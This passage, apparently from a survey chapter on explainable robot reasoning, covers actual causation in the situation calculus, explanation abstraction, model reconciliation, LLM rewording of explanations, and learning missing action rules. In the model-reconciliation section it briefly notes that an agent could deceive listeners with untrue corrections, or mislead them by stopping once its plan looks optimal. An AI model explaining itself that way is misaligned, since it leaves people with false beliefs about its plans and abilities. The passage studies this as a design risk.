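Pearl's method requires the modeller to decide whether the block robot may replan. When the first action changes, the robot's later actions stay the same if the modeller treats them as fixed inputs, but they change too if each has an equation for what the robot would choose in its current state.

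### Finding what caused an outcome

The same method can be used to look for causes. Under the but-for test, an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test fails when two people each roll a ball into the stack and either ball would have knocked it over. The stack would have fallen without the first ball, and also without the second, so neither ball counts as a cause under the test. A robot that answers "it would have fallen anyway" describes a different past without explaining what knocked the stack over.

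In the usual example, an arsonist drops a match in a forest and lightning strikes, and either is enough to start a fire. Joseph Halpern and Pearl's modified definition of a cause improves on the but-for test by letting us hold other facts as they actually were. An event or group of events is a cause if changing it while holding some of those facts fixed would have prevented the outcome, and if no smaller part of the group passes the same test.

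Batusov and Soutchanski discuss a case in which an assassin poisons a victim's coffee, and the victim drinks it and dies. If the assassin had not poisoned the coffee, a backup would have, so the assassin is not a cause under the but-for test. But the backup did not in fact poison the coffee. If we hold that fixed, the victim survives without the assassin's poison, so the assassin is a cause.

In the forest, holding facts fixed does not help, because the lightning really did strike. The methods give different verdicts:

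| Method | Cause of the fire |
|---|---|
| But-for test | Neither event by itself |
| Halpern and Pearl's modified definition | The match and the lightning together, each being part of the cause |
| NESS test | Each event |
| Batusov and Soutchanski | Whichever came first |

NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". The match and the lightning both pass the test because each is enough to start the fire without the other. Bochman (2018) builds a formal definition on a version of this test in *Actual Causality in a Logical Setting*.

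Batusov and Soutchanski reach their verdict by using the order of events. They work in the situation calculus, a logic in which each situation is the result of a sequence of actions. Given a history and an outcome, their method works backwards:

1. Find the action that made the outcome true, after which it stayed true.
2. Work out what had to be true just before, both for the action to be possible and for it to have that effect.
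3. Treat this condition as the new outcome and repeat, until no earlier action made the condition true.

For the robot holding the orange block, the steps are:

| Outcome | Action that achieved it | What had to be true before |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is holding the orange block. | pickup(orange), step 2 | The orange block is uncovered and the hand is empty. |
| The orange block is uncovered and the hand is empty. | putdown(blue, table), step 1 | The orange block is uncovered and the robot is holding the blue one. |
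| The orange block is uncovered and the robot is holding the blue one. | pickup(blue), step 0 | Only the blue block covers the orange one, nothing covers the blue one, and the hand is empty. |

The last condition was already true at the start, so the search ends with all three actions as causes. The backward search also works for the earlier example of the robot that had to finish with a cup on the table and a ball in its hand. Just before the robot picked up the ball, the cup had to be on the table and the hand had to be empty. Putting down the cup achieved both, and the method finds both contributions. It would find them even if the robot had put down the cup by accident, so it shows what an action contributed but not why the robot chose it.

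The method can also show that an action made no difference. In another of Batusov and Soutchanski's examples, an engineer flips a railway switch, which sends a train down the left track instead of the right. The tracks join again and the train arrives. The search works backwards from the arrival until it reaches a condition that is true whether or not she flipped the switch. It stops there, so the method does not count flipping the switch as a cause of the arrival.

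It is less successful with detours. Suppose the robot had picked up a toy pig and put it down again before it touched the blocks. The robot needed an empty hand to pick up the blue block, and putting down the pig emptied its hand. Both picking up the pig and putting it down therefore count as causes of the robot holding the orange block, even though the robot could have left the pig alone. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) contains a similar result, using a later definition by Khan and Lespérance. In its example, a system fails, somebody fixes it, and it fails again. The definition counts both failures and the repair as causes of the outcome.

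Liu and Belle return to the but-for idea. They look for the shortest opening part of the history after which the outcome stays true, and without which the remaining possible actions would not produce the outcome. This works well when the irrelevant actions come at the end, but that opening part also includes any that come before the decisive action.

Liu and Belle's definition gives a stranger result when a robot breaks two objects. The robot picks up a fragile object C and drops it, and C breaks. It then picks up a sturdy object D, cools it until it is brittle, and drops it, so D breaks too. Under the definition, the causes of at least one object breaking are picking up C, dropping C and picking up D. Picking up D is included because D would still break if only the other two actions were removed, and the robot could not cool or drop D without picking it up. Liu and Belle acknowledge that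 this seems counterintuitive. Batusov and Soutchanski's answer is that the robot picked up C and dropped it, which is a better explanation for a robot to give after an accident.

Some outcomes consist of something not changing. If a person catches the ball before it reaches the stack, somebody may ask why the stack is still standing. *Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality* (2019) distinguishes achievement causes, which bring a result about, from maintenance causes, which protect an existing result from a threat. No action during this history made the stack stand, so there is no achievement cause, but catching the ball would be a maintenance cause.

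Batusov and Soutchanski also assume that actions happen one after another, which does not fit a kitchen where two agents act at once. *On the Semantics of Actual Causality in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, by Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, extends this line of work to models in which several agents choose actions at the same time.

### Missing rules, side effects and chance

All these methods depend on the agent's rules. If the robot had no rule about collisions, it would still answer the question about the ball. It would predict that the stack would be fine, because inertia would keep the blue block stable. The answer would not reveal the missing rule, because the program assumes that an action has no effects beyond those it has rules for. Sridharan's robot once tried to pick up a heavy cup with an arm that was too light, because it did not yet have a rule against this.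 If asked beforehand, it would have predicted that the cup would be in its hand.

The search for causes has the same weakness. Batusov and Soutchanski assume that the rules include every effect of every action, and that nothing changes unless an action changes it. If a draught blows a card off the table but the draught is missing from the history, their method cannot identify it as the cause.

Missing facts are easier to handle than missing rules. If the robot does not know whether the orange block is in the ball's path, it can simulate both possibilities. It should say that the stack would become unstable if that happens in both simulations, and that it might if that happens in only one.

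A simulation can also produce effects that the questioner did not ask about. Sridharan's rules include a state constraint that an object in the robot's hand is wherever the robot is. If the robot is holding a book in the study and somebody asks what would happen if it went to the kitchen, the book would go there too. The questioner may need to know this most, but the simulated state also contains the positions of everything else in the house. The agent could run a second simulation without the event and report only the differences. This would leave out changes that would have happened anyway, such as a person opening the microwave.

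Dodampegama and Sridharan's procedure simulates only one possible future, although actions in their tests sometimes failed to have the expected effects. An agent that knows how often each action fails could instead run many simulations and report how often each outcome occurs.

For a question about the past, the agent also has to decide whether chance events would have turned out the same way. Take the object with the unseen surface again, with invented figures. Suppose one surface in five is irregular, a block always falls off an irregular surface, and the gripper makes a block fall off a flat one 10% of the time. Before the robot tries, the chance that a block will fall is 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.1) = 28%. After the green block falls, the chance that the surface is irregular rises to 0.2 / 0.28, or about 71%.

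If the gripper would have had a new 10% chance of failing with the blue block, the probability that the blue block would have fallen too is about 74%. If we hold the gripper's behaviour fixed along with the surface, the blue block would certainly have fallen, because whatever made the green one fall would have happened again. The robot should say which it assumes, and whether it would have replanned.

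Chance affects the search for causes too, since the same actions can lead to different histories. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) checks whether an action was a cause in each possible execution of a scenario. If the robot does not know whether the first ball reached the stack before the second, it could use such a check to say that the first ball may have knocked the stack over.

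## Fitting the answer to the question and the listener

An answer can follow from what an agent knows and still be of little use. If someone asks a delivery robot what happened to their book, a list of every grid cell the robot crossed would be accurate, but they would have to search it for the one detail they wanted. Besides deriving the answer, the agent has to work out how much to say, which object the question is about, and what the listener already knows.

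### How much to say

Sridharan and Meadows, in *Towards a Theory of Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration*, place every explanation on three axes:

- **Abstraction** is the resolution of the description. A robot can talk about rooms and whole objects, or about grid cells and parts of objects, such as the handle of a cup.
- **Specificity** is how many considerations the explanation covers. A robot that took the longer of two corridors could say only that the shorter one was crowded. It could also mention its energy level, whether it could move safely, and its aim of completing tasks safely.
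- **Verbosity** is how fully the robot describes what it covers. When asked about a plan, it could give only the last action and how this achieved the goal, or all the actions, or all the actions with their preconditions and effects.

In their main example, a robot has taken one book to the study and brought another from there to an engineer. The table gives its account at two levels of abstraction, slightly shortened:

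| Coarse | Fine |
|---|---|
| I moved to the study. | I moved to cell c2 in the study, and then to cell c4. |
| I put down a small programming book. | I put down a small programming book with a hard cover. |
| I picked up a large robotics book. | I picked up the large robotics book, which has a soft cover, by its spine. |
| I moved to the office. | I moved to cell c2 of the study, and then to cell c7 of the office. |
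| I gave the book to the engineer. | I gave the book to the engineer. |

Most people would prefer the coarse explanation, but an engineer whose book arrived with a torn spine would want the fine one. The robot plans at both resolutions, so it doesn't have to make up the extra detail.

The robot chooses a setting from cues in the question. "Very briefly tell me" lowers the verbosity, and a request for more detail switches to the finer resolution. Without a cue, the robot keeps the setting from the previous exchange or uses a default. Specificity and verbosity are separate choices in the theory, but the software raises and lowers them together, so a listener cannot ask for all the reasons in a few words.

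Shorter answers are not always easier to follow. A robot baker first said that it had poured cocoa from a small yellow bowl into a large red one. When asked to be concise, it called the bowls "bowl5" and "mixing_bowl1", which are shorter names but don't help someone who can see the bowls but not the robot's labels. After a second request, the robot gave a better answer by merging the pouring and mixing steps and saying that it had mixed flour, butter, sugar, cocoa and cornflakes.

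Sridharan and Meadows ran 10,000 simulated trials to measure how long it takes to construct explanations. When they increased the number of cells in each room from 4 to 100, the simplest explanations took about three times as long and the most detailed about 86 times as long, though both still took little time compared with planning. They counted an explanation as reasonable if it included most of the objects and attributes in a reference explanation, and every explanation met this standard. The test doesn't measure whether a listener would find an explanation too long, and they left studies with people for later.

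### When the question is ambiguous

Before the robot can explain why it picked up "the yellow object", it has to know which one the questioner means. Mota and Sridharan (2021), in *Answer me this*, have the robot ask a question of its own. It compares the possible questions by three measures, and uses each measure only to choose among those that the previous one left tied:

1. Choose the attributes that leave the fewest matching objects.
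2. Use as few attributes as possible, since a long question is more likely to confuse people.
3. Prefer attributes that people like to use and that the robot detects easily.

Suppose that a scene contains a yellow duck, a yellow cylinder and a yellow block, all of medium size, and somebody says "Please pick up the yellow object". The robot can ask about size, shape or both:

| Robot asks about | Objects that match the reply | Attributes used |
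|---|---|---|
| Size | 3 | 1 |
| Shape | 1 | 1 |
| Size and shape | 1 | 2 |

The first measure rules out size, and the second rules out the longer question, so the robot asks for the object's shape.

If the three objects had also differed in size, questions about size and shape would have tied, and the robot would have needed the third measure. This is a weighted sum, and in Mota and Sridharan's illustration the weights are 0.6 and 0.4:

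```
rank  =  0.6 × (people's preference)  +  0.4 × (ease of detection)

colour:  0.6 × 0.5  +  0.4 × 0.9  =  0.66
size:    0.6 × 0.3  +  0.4 × 0.8  =  0.50
shape:   0.6 × 0.2  +  0.4 × 0.6  =  0.36
```

The robot would therefore ask about size. (The paper calls the second quantity "detection complexity" and describes it as a level of difficulty. Since a higher value raises the rank, the formula makes sense only if it measures ease.)

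The robot can also use its axioms to narrow the choice. When somebody asks it to put a mug on the yellow object, it rules out the duck, which has an irregular surface. The cylinder has a red block on top of it, so the robot asks whether it should put the mug on the yellow block. This method favours whatever the robot can do most easily, which may not be what the person wants. In another example, somebody asks the robot to move the yellow object onto a green cube. The robot suggests the duck because nothing is on top of it, but the person wants the cylinder, even though the robot must clear other objects away first.

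The same procedure works when the person asks for an explanation. After that task, the person asks why the robot put "the cube" on the table. It had put both a red cube and a yellow cube there, so it asks which colour they mean. When they say yellow, it explains that the yellow cube was on top of the green cube, where the cylinder had to go. The three measures would not help if the robot had put the same cube on the table twice, because the two actions would differ only in time. The robot would then have to ask which occasion the person meant.

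Mota and Sridharan tested the method on 200 simulated scenes, with between 2 and 10 objects matching each ambiguous question. Their robot needed to ask one clarifying question, whereas a robot that chose attributes at random needed at least two on average. Using the axioms also made its answers more accurate. However, random choice is an easy method to beat. No people took part, so the results do not show whether a person would find the robot's questions natural.

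### Finding what the listener has wrong

Even a clear question can have several true answers, and the most useful one often depends on what the questioner believes. In *Non-monotonic Logical Reasoning and Theory of Mind for Transparency in HRI*, Jakubczak, Sridharan and Mansouri give a robot a model of each user. (Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to oneself and others.) Each model has the same form as the robot's own knowledge, with axioms and a history. The robot solves the model as a logic program, and the answer set contains what the robot thinks the user believes.

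In their example, a retired woman called Mary asks the robot for her cookbook, which she keeps in a box in the kitchen. The robot finds a crossword puzzle in the box, and eventually finds the cookbook in the living room. Mary asks why it went there. The robot selects its answer as follows:

1. It collects the objects and places that bear on the question and the goal: the cookbook, the robot itself, and all the rooms.
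2. It compares Mary's beliefs about these with its own, and finds that she believes the cookbook is in the kitchen.
3. It keeps only what this disagreement involves, which is the cookbook, the kitchen and the living room.
4. It looks up the events and observations that concern these three.

The robot leaves out the bedroom and replies that it found the cookbook in the living room, perhaps because somebody had moved it from the kitchen. If Mary then asks what was in the box, the disagreement is about its contents, so the robot mentions the crossword puzzle.

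The first reply corrects Mary's belief but does not quite answer her question. The robot found the book only after it arrived in the living room, so finding the book cannot be why it went there. It went because the book was not in the box and it had to look elsewhere. Comparing beliefs can therefore help the robot choose among its reasons, but the robot should start from the reasons for the action, which the earlier procedures derive.

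Jakubczak and colleagues wrote the model of Mary themselves and left learning such models for future work. Their evidence consists of these two exchanges.

### Model reconciliation

When a listener thinks that a plan is a poor one, the cause may be a mistaken belief about the world or about what the robot can do. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat an explanation as a set of corrections to the listener's model. The agent looks for the smallest set that makes its plan optimal there too. If L is the listener's model and E is a set of corrections, each of which must agree with the agent's own model, the condition is:

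```
cost of the agent's plan in (L + E)  =  cost of the best plan in (L + E)
```

As a small case, suppose that the robot must put a blue block on a green object. There is a green stone with nothing on it, and a green cube with a red block on top. The stone has an irregular surface, but the listener cannot see this from where they are sitting. The robot makes this plan:

```
step 0:  pickup(red)
step 1:  putdown(red, table)
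step 2:  pickup(blue)
step 3:  putdown(blue, green_cube)
```

The listener would have put the blue block straight onto the stone, which takes two actions. Suppose they also do not know that a cup on the table is too heavy for the robot to lift. The agent could make either correction:

| Correction | Length of the best plan in the listener's model | Is the robot's plan optimal there? |
|---|---|---|
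| None | 2 | No |
| The cup is too heavy to lift. | 2 | No |
| The stone has an irregular surface. | 4 | Yes |

The smallest explanation is therefore that the stone has an irregular surface. The robot does not mention the cup, because the cup does not affect this plan.

Now suppose the listener also does not know that the robot avoids putting things on irregular surfaces. If the robot tells them only that the stone is irregular, or only the rule, they will still expect the two-action plan, so the smallest explanation now contains both. The axiom search described earlier would have given both listeners the same answer, "Because the stone has an irregular surface", which is enough only for the one who knows the rule.

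When an agent explains a belief, it may also have to correct one of the listener's beliefs. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) gives an example with two knowledge bases. The agent believes *a* and "if *a*, then *b*", and concludes *b*. The listener accepts the conditional but believes that *a* is false. To reach the same conclusion without contradiction, the listener has to drop that belief and accept *a*, so the agent should point out the disagreement as well as give *a* as the reason.

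#### When the smallest explanation is too small

An explanation that satisfies listeners now may no longer satisfy them once they learn more. Chakraborti and colleagues show this with a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. A person who knows none of this wonders why the robot tucked in its arm before carrying a block to another place.

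The smallest explanation is that the robot can move only with its arm tucked in. If the person later learns that the torso must also be down, the plan will seem to lack a step, because they do not know that tucking in the arm lowers the torso. A longer explanation avoids this problem by including two facts: the robot can move only with its torso down, and tucking in the arm lowers it. Chakraborti and colleagues call this explanation monotonic because no further true correction can make the plan look wrong.

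To measure the difference, they created imaginary listeners by randomly deleting parts of planning models. In four block-stacking problems with ten differences between the models, the smallest explanations contained two or three corrections and the monotonic ones three to five. The search can be slow because it has to find the best plan again for each set of corrections it tries. It took 2 to 19 seconds with three differences, but 48 seconds to almost two hours with ten. An approximate version replaces the test for optimality with simpler checks. In two of four delivery problems, it returned three corrections when the exact search had found that five were necessary, so the robot's plan would still have looked worse than some alternative.

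Other problems come from the definition. It assumes the listener can plan as well as the computer, but a person with all the right facts may still not see that there is no shorter plan. There may also be several smallest explanations, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* reports that users value some more than others, even when they are equivalent in theory. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether an explanation needs an optimal plan at all. In hybrid systems, which combine separate actions with continuous change, no algorithm can find optimal plans in every case.

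Explanations can also mislead people. Chakraborti and colleagues note that an agent could deceive its listeners if its corrections did not have to be true. Even true corrections can mislead, because the agent stops once its plan looks optimal to the listener. In the stone example, the listener would still believe that the robot could lift the cup.

### Does the agent need to know the listener's model?

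Nobody can give the agent a complete model of what a listener believes. Chakraborti and colleagues accept that the agent would have to learn this model, but in their paper they assume that it is available and in the same planning language as the agent's own. There are at least three ways around this problem.

One approach is to learn which statements help people understand a robot, without learning what those people believe. In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019) show people individual steps of a robot's behaviour with some explanatory statements, and ask whether each step makes sense. From the replies, a program learns to predict which statements would make a step understandable to similar people. The robot can then choose the set that works and takes the least effort to communicate. In their example, a warehouse robot sometimes makes a detour to a docking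 station, either to recharge or because it is carrying a fragile box that needs a quality check. Telling a new employee that the station recharges the robot will not help if the employee thinks its battery is full. Earlier employees' replies could reveal this, but only if those employees were confused about the same things. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that they were, and that the order of the statements makes no difference.

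Another approach is to infer the mistaken belief from the question. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, do this for a robot arm on a wheelchair. If the user asks why it cannot pick up the purple mug, they presumably believe that there is a purple mug and that the arm can lift it. A language model matches the user's words to the robot's records and checks for a mismatch in this order:

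1. If the robot does not know that kind of object, it says so.
2. If it believes that it can already do what the user asked, it says that instead.
3. If it knows the object but does not detect one in the scene, it says that it cannot find it.
4. If the action has an unmet precondition, it names the precondition. Otherwise, it says that it has not learned the action.

The user can also correct the robot. If the robot says that the microwave is closed and the user replies "But the microwave is open!", the robot changes its record. Chakraborti and colleagues leave out this case, in which the listener is right and the agent is wrong. However, a mistaken user can give the robot a false belief. The robot can also find only the disagreements that a question reveals, so it would not notice that somebody had misunderstood a plan they never asked about.

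The third approach relies more on the listener, as in the replanning method of Krarup and colleagues. The method allows the user and the planner to have different models but does not try to represent the user's. This avoids a wrong guess about the user's beliefs, but the user has to think of the right alternatives to ask about.

### Templates and language models

Once the agent has chosen what to say, it has to put that into words. Most of the systems described so far use templates. For example, Sridharan and Meadows turn pick_up(rob1, book2) into "the robot picked up the robotics book". A programmer can test each template once, and the same literal always produces the same sentence. A misleading template, such as the stock phrase about "more important rules" in the shopping example, will mislead in the same way every time until somebody corrects it. Templates also tend to sound stilted,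 and somebody has to write one for each kind of statement.

A language model can reword statements that no programmer anticipated, and it can respond to requests such as "make it shorter". But it may also leave something out, add something or change the meaning, and it need not make the same mistake twice. (Here it only rewords an answer that another program has derived. An agent whose decisions come from a language model raises different problems.)

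Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of rewording in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*. They used an ontology, a formal vocabulary of the types of things in a domain and the relations between them, to describe how a robot and a person inspected trays of 12 metal cases for computer drives. The robot left any case it was unsure about to the person.

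They recorded 18 inspections, all with the same person, and calculated how long each one took, how many tasks it involved, and how often the robot was unsure. An existing program then compared every pair of inspections, which gives 18 × 17 / 2 = 153 pairs, and wrote a narrative about each at three levels of detail. The narratives are accurate but clumsy, with phrases such as "is cheaper plan than and is shorter plan than". A language model with 20 billion parameters, gpt-oss:20b, rewrote them. Its instructions were to make the text shorter, use easier language and keep the meaning. The averages were:

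| | Least detail | Medium | Most detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words before | 28 | 742 | 1,789 |
| Words after | 19 | 105 | 132 |
| Reading ease before | 87 | 68 | 48 |
| Reading ease after | 86 | 81 | 85 |
| Similarity to the original | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

Reading ease is the Flesch score, which is higher for texts with short words and sentences. The longer narratives became clearly shorter and easier to read by this measure, while the shortest were already easy. When the researchers asked for a still shorter version, the model roughly halved the most detailed explanations, and their similarity to the original fell from 0.79 to 0.71. In one bad failure, the model cut a 4,876-word narrative to 941 words, but the result scored far worse for reading ease than the original. Each explanation took roughly 10 to 20 seconds, which is slow for a conversation. The researchers did not ask any users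 whether they understood the explanations.

### Would the similarity score catch a changed reason?

Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues conclude from the similarity scores that the rewritten explanations kept their meaning. The score is the cosine similarity of the two texts' word counts after common words are removed. It is 1 when the texts use the same remaining words in the same proportions, and 0 when they share none. Word order does not affect it.

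We can try it on the block robot. Suppose that the original explanation is "The robot lifted the blue block because the orange block was below it". After removing common words, we have "robot", "lifted", "blue", "orange", and "block" twice. (The software library they used has a standard list of common English words, which includes "because", "below" and also "not".) Three possible rewrites score as follows:

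| Rewrite | Is it right? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| It picked up the blue cube to get at the orange one underneath. | Yes | 0.32 |
| The robot lifted the blue block because the orange block was heavy. | No | 0.94 |
| The robot lifted the orange block because the blue block was below it. | No | 1.00 |

The correct rewrite scores lowest because it uses different words. The rewrite with a false reason scores higher than any average in the study, and the one that swaps the two blocks gets a perfect score. In the study's own material, swapping the names of two inspections would make the worse one appear better without changing the score. So the score would not reliably detect a changed reason. The language model did not necessarily make such mistakes, and in the study's printed example it kept all six figures and described both inspections correctly.

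A better check would compare statements instead of words. A program could turn the rewritten text back into literals, reject any that are not in the original, and make sure the ones the listener needs are still there. It would reject "the orange block was heavy" because the agent never derived that statement. If a language model does this translation, it can make mistakes, so it would be sensible to keep the template version available for anyone who wants to compare it with the rewritten text.

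## Learning missing rules, and how accurate the answers are

Comparing an agent's answer with the literals it derived will catch mistakes in the wording but not in the rules. The agent cannot cite a rule it lacks, and it will cite a false rule if it has learned one.

### From a failed action to a new rule

Sridharan's robot that tried to lift a heavy cup with a light arm did not stay ignorant of the rule it lacked. After the attempt failed, it observed the cup's weight and its own arm, and learned an executability condition, shown here in simpler notation:

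```
impossible pickup(robot, C)  if  arm(robot, light), weight(C, heavy)
```

The robot can now answer that it was forbidden to lift the cup because its arm is light and the cup is heavy. Before it learned this rule, a search for the reason would have found nothing.

The robot notices the gap because the outcome differs from its prediction. The type of mismatch suggests the type of rule that is missing:

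| Mismatch | Likely gap | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An expected literal is absent. | Executability condition | The cup should be in the robot's hand, but it is not. |
| An unexpected literal is present. | Causal law | The robot picks up a block and finds it in its hand, although no rule predicted this. |

One failure does not show which conditions mattered, since the cup also had a colour, a size and a location. Mota, Sridharan and Leonardis, in *Integrated Commonsense Reasoning and Deep Learning for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics*, give the steps in between:

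1. Simulate the action from many starting states.
2. For each run, keep the literals that mention an object involved in the action, replace the particular objects with variables, and record whether the outcome matched the prediction. (For a missing causal law, record whether the unexpected literal appeared.)
3. Build a decision tree by repeatedly splitting the examples on the attribute that best separates the outcomes.
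4. Turn a branch into a candidate axiom if at least 95% of its examples have the same outcome and it covers at least 5% of all examples.
5. Discard candidates with less than 5% support in a separate set of examples, and keep those that recur over several rounds of learning.

Mota and colleagues say that the simulations in step 1 follow the robot's logic program. But a simulation that used only the robot's existing axioms would always match its predictions, so the true outcomes must come from another source. In their main test, the researchers had deleted the missing axioms from a complete program, which could therefore have supplied the outcomes. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would have no complete program to consult, so it would have to learn the outcomes by acting, for example by lifting more cups.

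Mota and colleagues estimate that about 15% of their robot's manipulations went wrong, although they assume hardware failures are too rare to affect learning. If the robot learned only from physical attempts, a block it tried to pick up would end up in its hand about 85% of the time, and the correct causal law would not meet the 95% requirement.

### How an irrelevant condition gets in

The tree chooses its splits by entropy, which measures how mixed a group of outcomes is. If p is the proportion of failures, the entropy is:

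```
H  =  −p log₂ p  −  (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)
```

This is 0 when all the outcomes are the same and 1 when half are failures. Suppose that a robot with one light arm and one strong arm has made ten attempts to lift cups (the figures are invented):

| Arm | Cup | Colour | Attempts | Lifted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Heavy | Red | 4 | No |
| Strong | Heavy | Red | 1 | Yes |
| Light | Light | Red | 1 | Yes |
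| Strong | Heavy | Blue | 2 | Yes |
| Light | Light | Blue | 2 | Yes |

Four of the ten attempts failed, so the entropy is 0.97. Splitting by colour reduces it by 0.42, whereas splitting by weight or by arm reduces it by only 0.28. The program therefore splits by colour first, then uses weight and arm to separate the four failures from the two successes with red cups. The resulting branch covers 40% of the examples and contains only failures, so it easily passes both thresholds:

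```
impossible pickup(robot, C)  if  colour(C, red), arm(robot, light), weight(C, heavy)
```

The rule includes colour because the robot never tried to lift a heavy blue cup with its light arm. If it made four such attempts and they all failed, splitting by colour would reduce entropy by only 0.02, compared with 0.32 for splitting by either weight or arm. The tree would then use only weight and arm, and the new rule would be correct.

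Mota and colleagues add a further step to remove such conditions. The program groups axioms that have the same head and share at least one condition. It then tests each combination of one axiom from every group on ten labelled scenes and keeps the most accurate combination. This works if the scenes include a case on which the axioms disagree. For example, if no scene contained a heavy blue cup, the rule with the colour condition and the rule without it would score the same.

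The robot also gives each axiom a strength, which decays exponentially unless the robot uses the axiom or learns it again. The robot eventually deletes axioms whose strength falls below a threshold. This removes rules that are no longer useful, but it could also remove a correct rule about heavy cups if the robot did not encounter a heavy cup for a long time.

Decay may not remove a prohibition that is too broad. If the robot had wrongly learned never to lift red cups, its planner would avoid them, so no failed prediction would reveal the mistake. The rule would also keep its strength if blocking an action counts as using it. A prohibition with an unnecessary condition is easier to correct. If the robot had learned never to lift heavy red cups, when it can't lift heavy cups of any color, it would still try to lift a heavy blue cup and fail.

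### Where neural networks come in

The same robot learns state constraints from images. It has to judge whether each object in a scene is stable and whether another object hides it from view. It first tries to answer using its axioms. If they give no answer, or a wrong answer on a labelled training image, the robot selects the relevant parts of the image and trains a convolutional neural network, a type of network that learns visual patterns, to assign them labels such as "unstable". *Commonsense Reasoning to Guide Deep Learning for Scene Understanding* (Sridharan and Mota, 2020) describes this as a way to build networks from few training examples.

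The decision-tree program uses the same training images to look for a rule the robot was missing. If it finds one, the robot may be able to judge similar scenes without the network. After training, the robot has no labels to check its answers against, so a wrong answer from the axioms does not lead it to consult the network or learn a new rule.

Suppose the network labels a block on a tennis ball as unstable, and somebody asks why the robot believes this. Belief tracing ends at the network's output, so the robot can report only the label, the part of the image it came from, and the network's confidence if the robot stored it. It cannot report which property of the ball led to the label.

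The robot may also have learned an axiom that objects on irregular surfaces are unstable. Citing this axiom explains the robot's belief accurately only if the axiom produced the belief. If the network produced it, citing the axiom is a post-hoc explanation, an account built after the fact by a model other than the one that made the decision. Mota and colleagues suggest that their approach helps people understand the networks, because the axioms and the networks are learned from the same samples. But two models can learn from the same images and reach the same label for different reasons. The network might have responded to the ball's colour, for example. The program therefore needs to record whether it used the axiom or the network.

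The robot also highlights parts of the image when it answers. For example, when it explains that it picked up the blue cube because the red one was below it, it highlights both cubes. The highlighting shows which objects the answer is about, not what a network responded to.

Other observations come from a separate vision program. The threshold for treating them as certain might be a probability of 0.9, but Mota and colleagues put the error rate for recognising spatial relations at about 15%.

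### Recovering deleted rules

Sridharan reports an experiment that tested how well a robot learns rules about actions after five axioms are removed from its knowledge. Two were the causal laws for picking up and putting down an object. The other three banned lifting a covered object, lifting an object with a full hand, and putting down an object the robot is not holding.

The researchers ran the learning program 20 times and measured precision (the share of learned axioms that were correct) and recall (the share of missing axioms that the robot recovered). They scored the results in two ways. Strict scoring counts an axiom with an irrelevant condition as wrong, and relaxed scoring accepts it:

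| Scoring | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 69% | 78% |
| Relaxed | 96% | 95% |

So the robot usually found the right rule, but about a quarter of the axioms it learned were correct only if we ignore an extra condition. Sridharan gives this example, again in simpler notation:

```
putdown(R, A, B) causes ¬in_hand(R, A)  if  ¬in_hand(R, C)
```

The condition is met if there is some object C that the robot is not holding. This is nearly always true, so the condition makes no difference to the robot's predictions, but it could still appear in an explanation. For example, if asked why it believes that the blue block is no longer in its hand, the robot could answer that it put the block on the table and was not holding the pig.

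Dodampegama and Sridharan got different results in two simulated games. They removed three axioms from a fort game and four from a football game, then ran the learning program 20 times in each. Precision, measured over the literals in the learned axioms, was 1.00 in the fort game and 0.89 in the football game, but recall was only 0.43 and 0.47. They explain that the program rejected correct axioms when the agent had too little experience to support them, and they report that recall improved with more experience. Even an incomplete set of learned axioms helped the guards win more often under three of the four policies tested. Under one of those three, they won 46% of games instead of 38%. Under the fourth policy, they won 21% with or without the learned axioms.

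The learned axioms also changed the plans that the tabletop robot had to explain. The share of plans that failed to reach the goal fell from 49% to zero in real scenes and from 40% to zero in simulated ones. Plans became 15% longer in real scenes and 23% longer in simulated ones, probably because many of the shorter plans had relied on impossible actions, such as pulling a block out from under another. The share of suboptimal plans rose from 46% to 70% in simulated scenes, although Sridharan says that the learned axioms reduced the number of such plans.

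### Accuracy by type of question

For the explanation experiment, the researchers created 40 arrangements of real objects and gave the robot five goals for each, which produced 200 plans. They asked 800 questions, four about each plan. The robot had to describe the plan, justify a randomly chosen action, explain why it had not done a randomly altered version of that action, and justify a related belief. They did the same with 40 simulated scenes, which contained more objects.

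They compared the literals in each answer with a reference answer. Here precision is the share of literals in the answer that are also in the reference, and recall is the share of literals in the reference that are also in the answer. The table uses the figures from Mota and colleagues, who report the same experiments with less rounding. The arrows run from the score without the learned axioms to the score with them:

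| Question | Scenes | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the plan | Real | 78.5 → 100 | 67.5 → 100 |
| | Simulated | 70.8 → 100 | 58.0 → 100 |
| Why this action? | Real | 76.3 → 95.3 | 66.8 → 95.3 |
| | Simulated | 65.6 → 93.0 | 57.8 → 93.0 |
| Why not that one? | Real | 96.6 → 96.6 | 64.0 → 100 |
| | Simulated | 90.5 → 96.4 | 65.2 → 100 |
| Why this belief? | Real | 96.7 → 99.0 | 95.6 → 100 |
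| | Simulated | 92.7 → 98.4 | 90.3 → 99.2 |

Precision on "why not" questions in real scenes was the only score that did not improve. Before rounding, it fell slightly, from 96.61% to 96.55%. Without the learned axioms, nearly all the reasons the robot gave were right, but it missed about a third of the reasons it should have given. With the axioms, it gave those missing reasons too, as in the heavy-cup example.

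Beliefs improved least, because many of them did not depend on the missing axioms. Sridharan attributes the remaining errors to extra literals in the answers, but these cannot explain all of them. Extra literals lower precision but not recall, and recall on "why" questions stayed below 100%. On those questions, precision equals recall in both kinds of scene, as we would expect if the robot sometimes gave one wrong reason instead of the right one.

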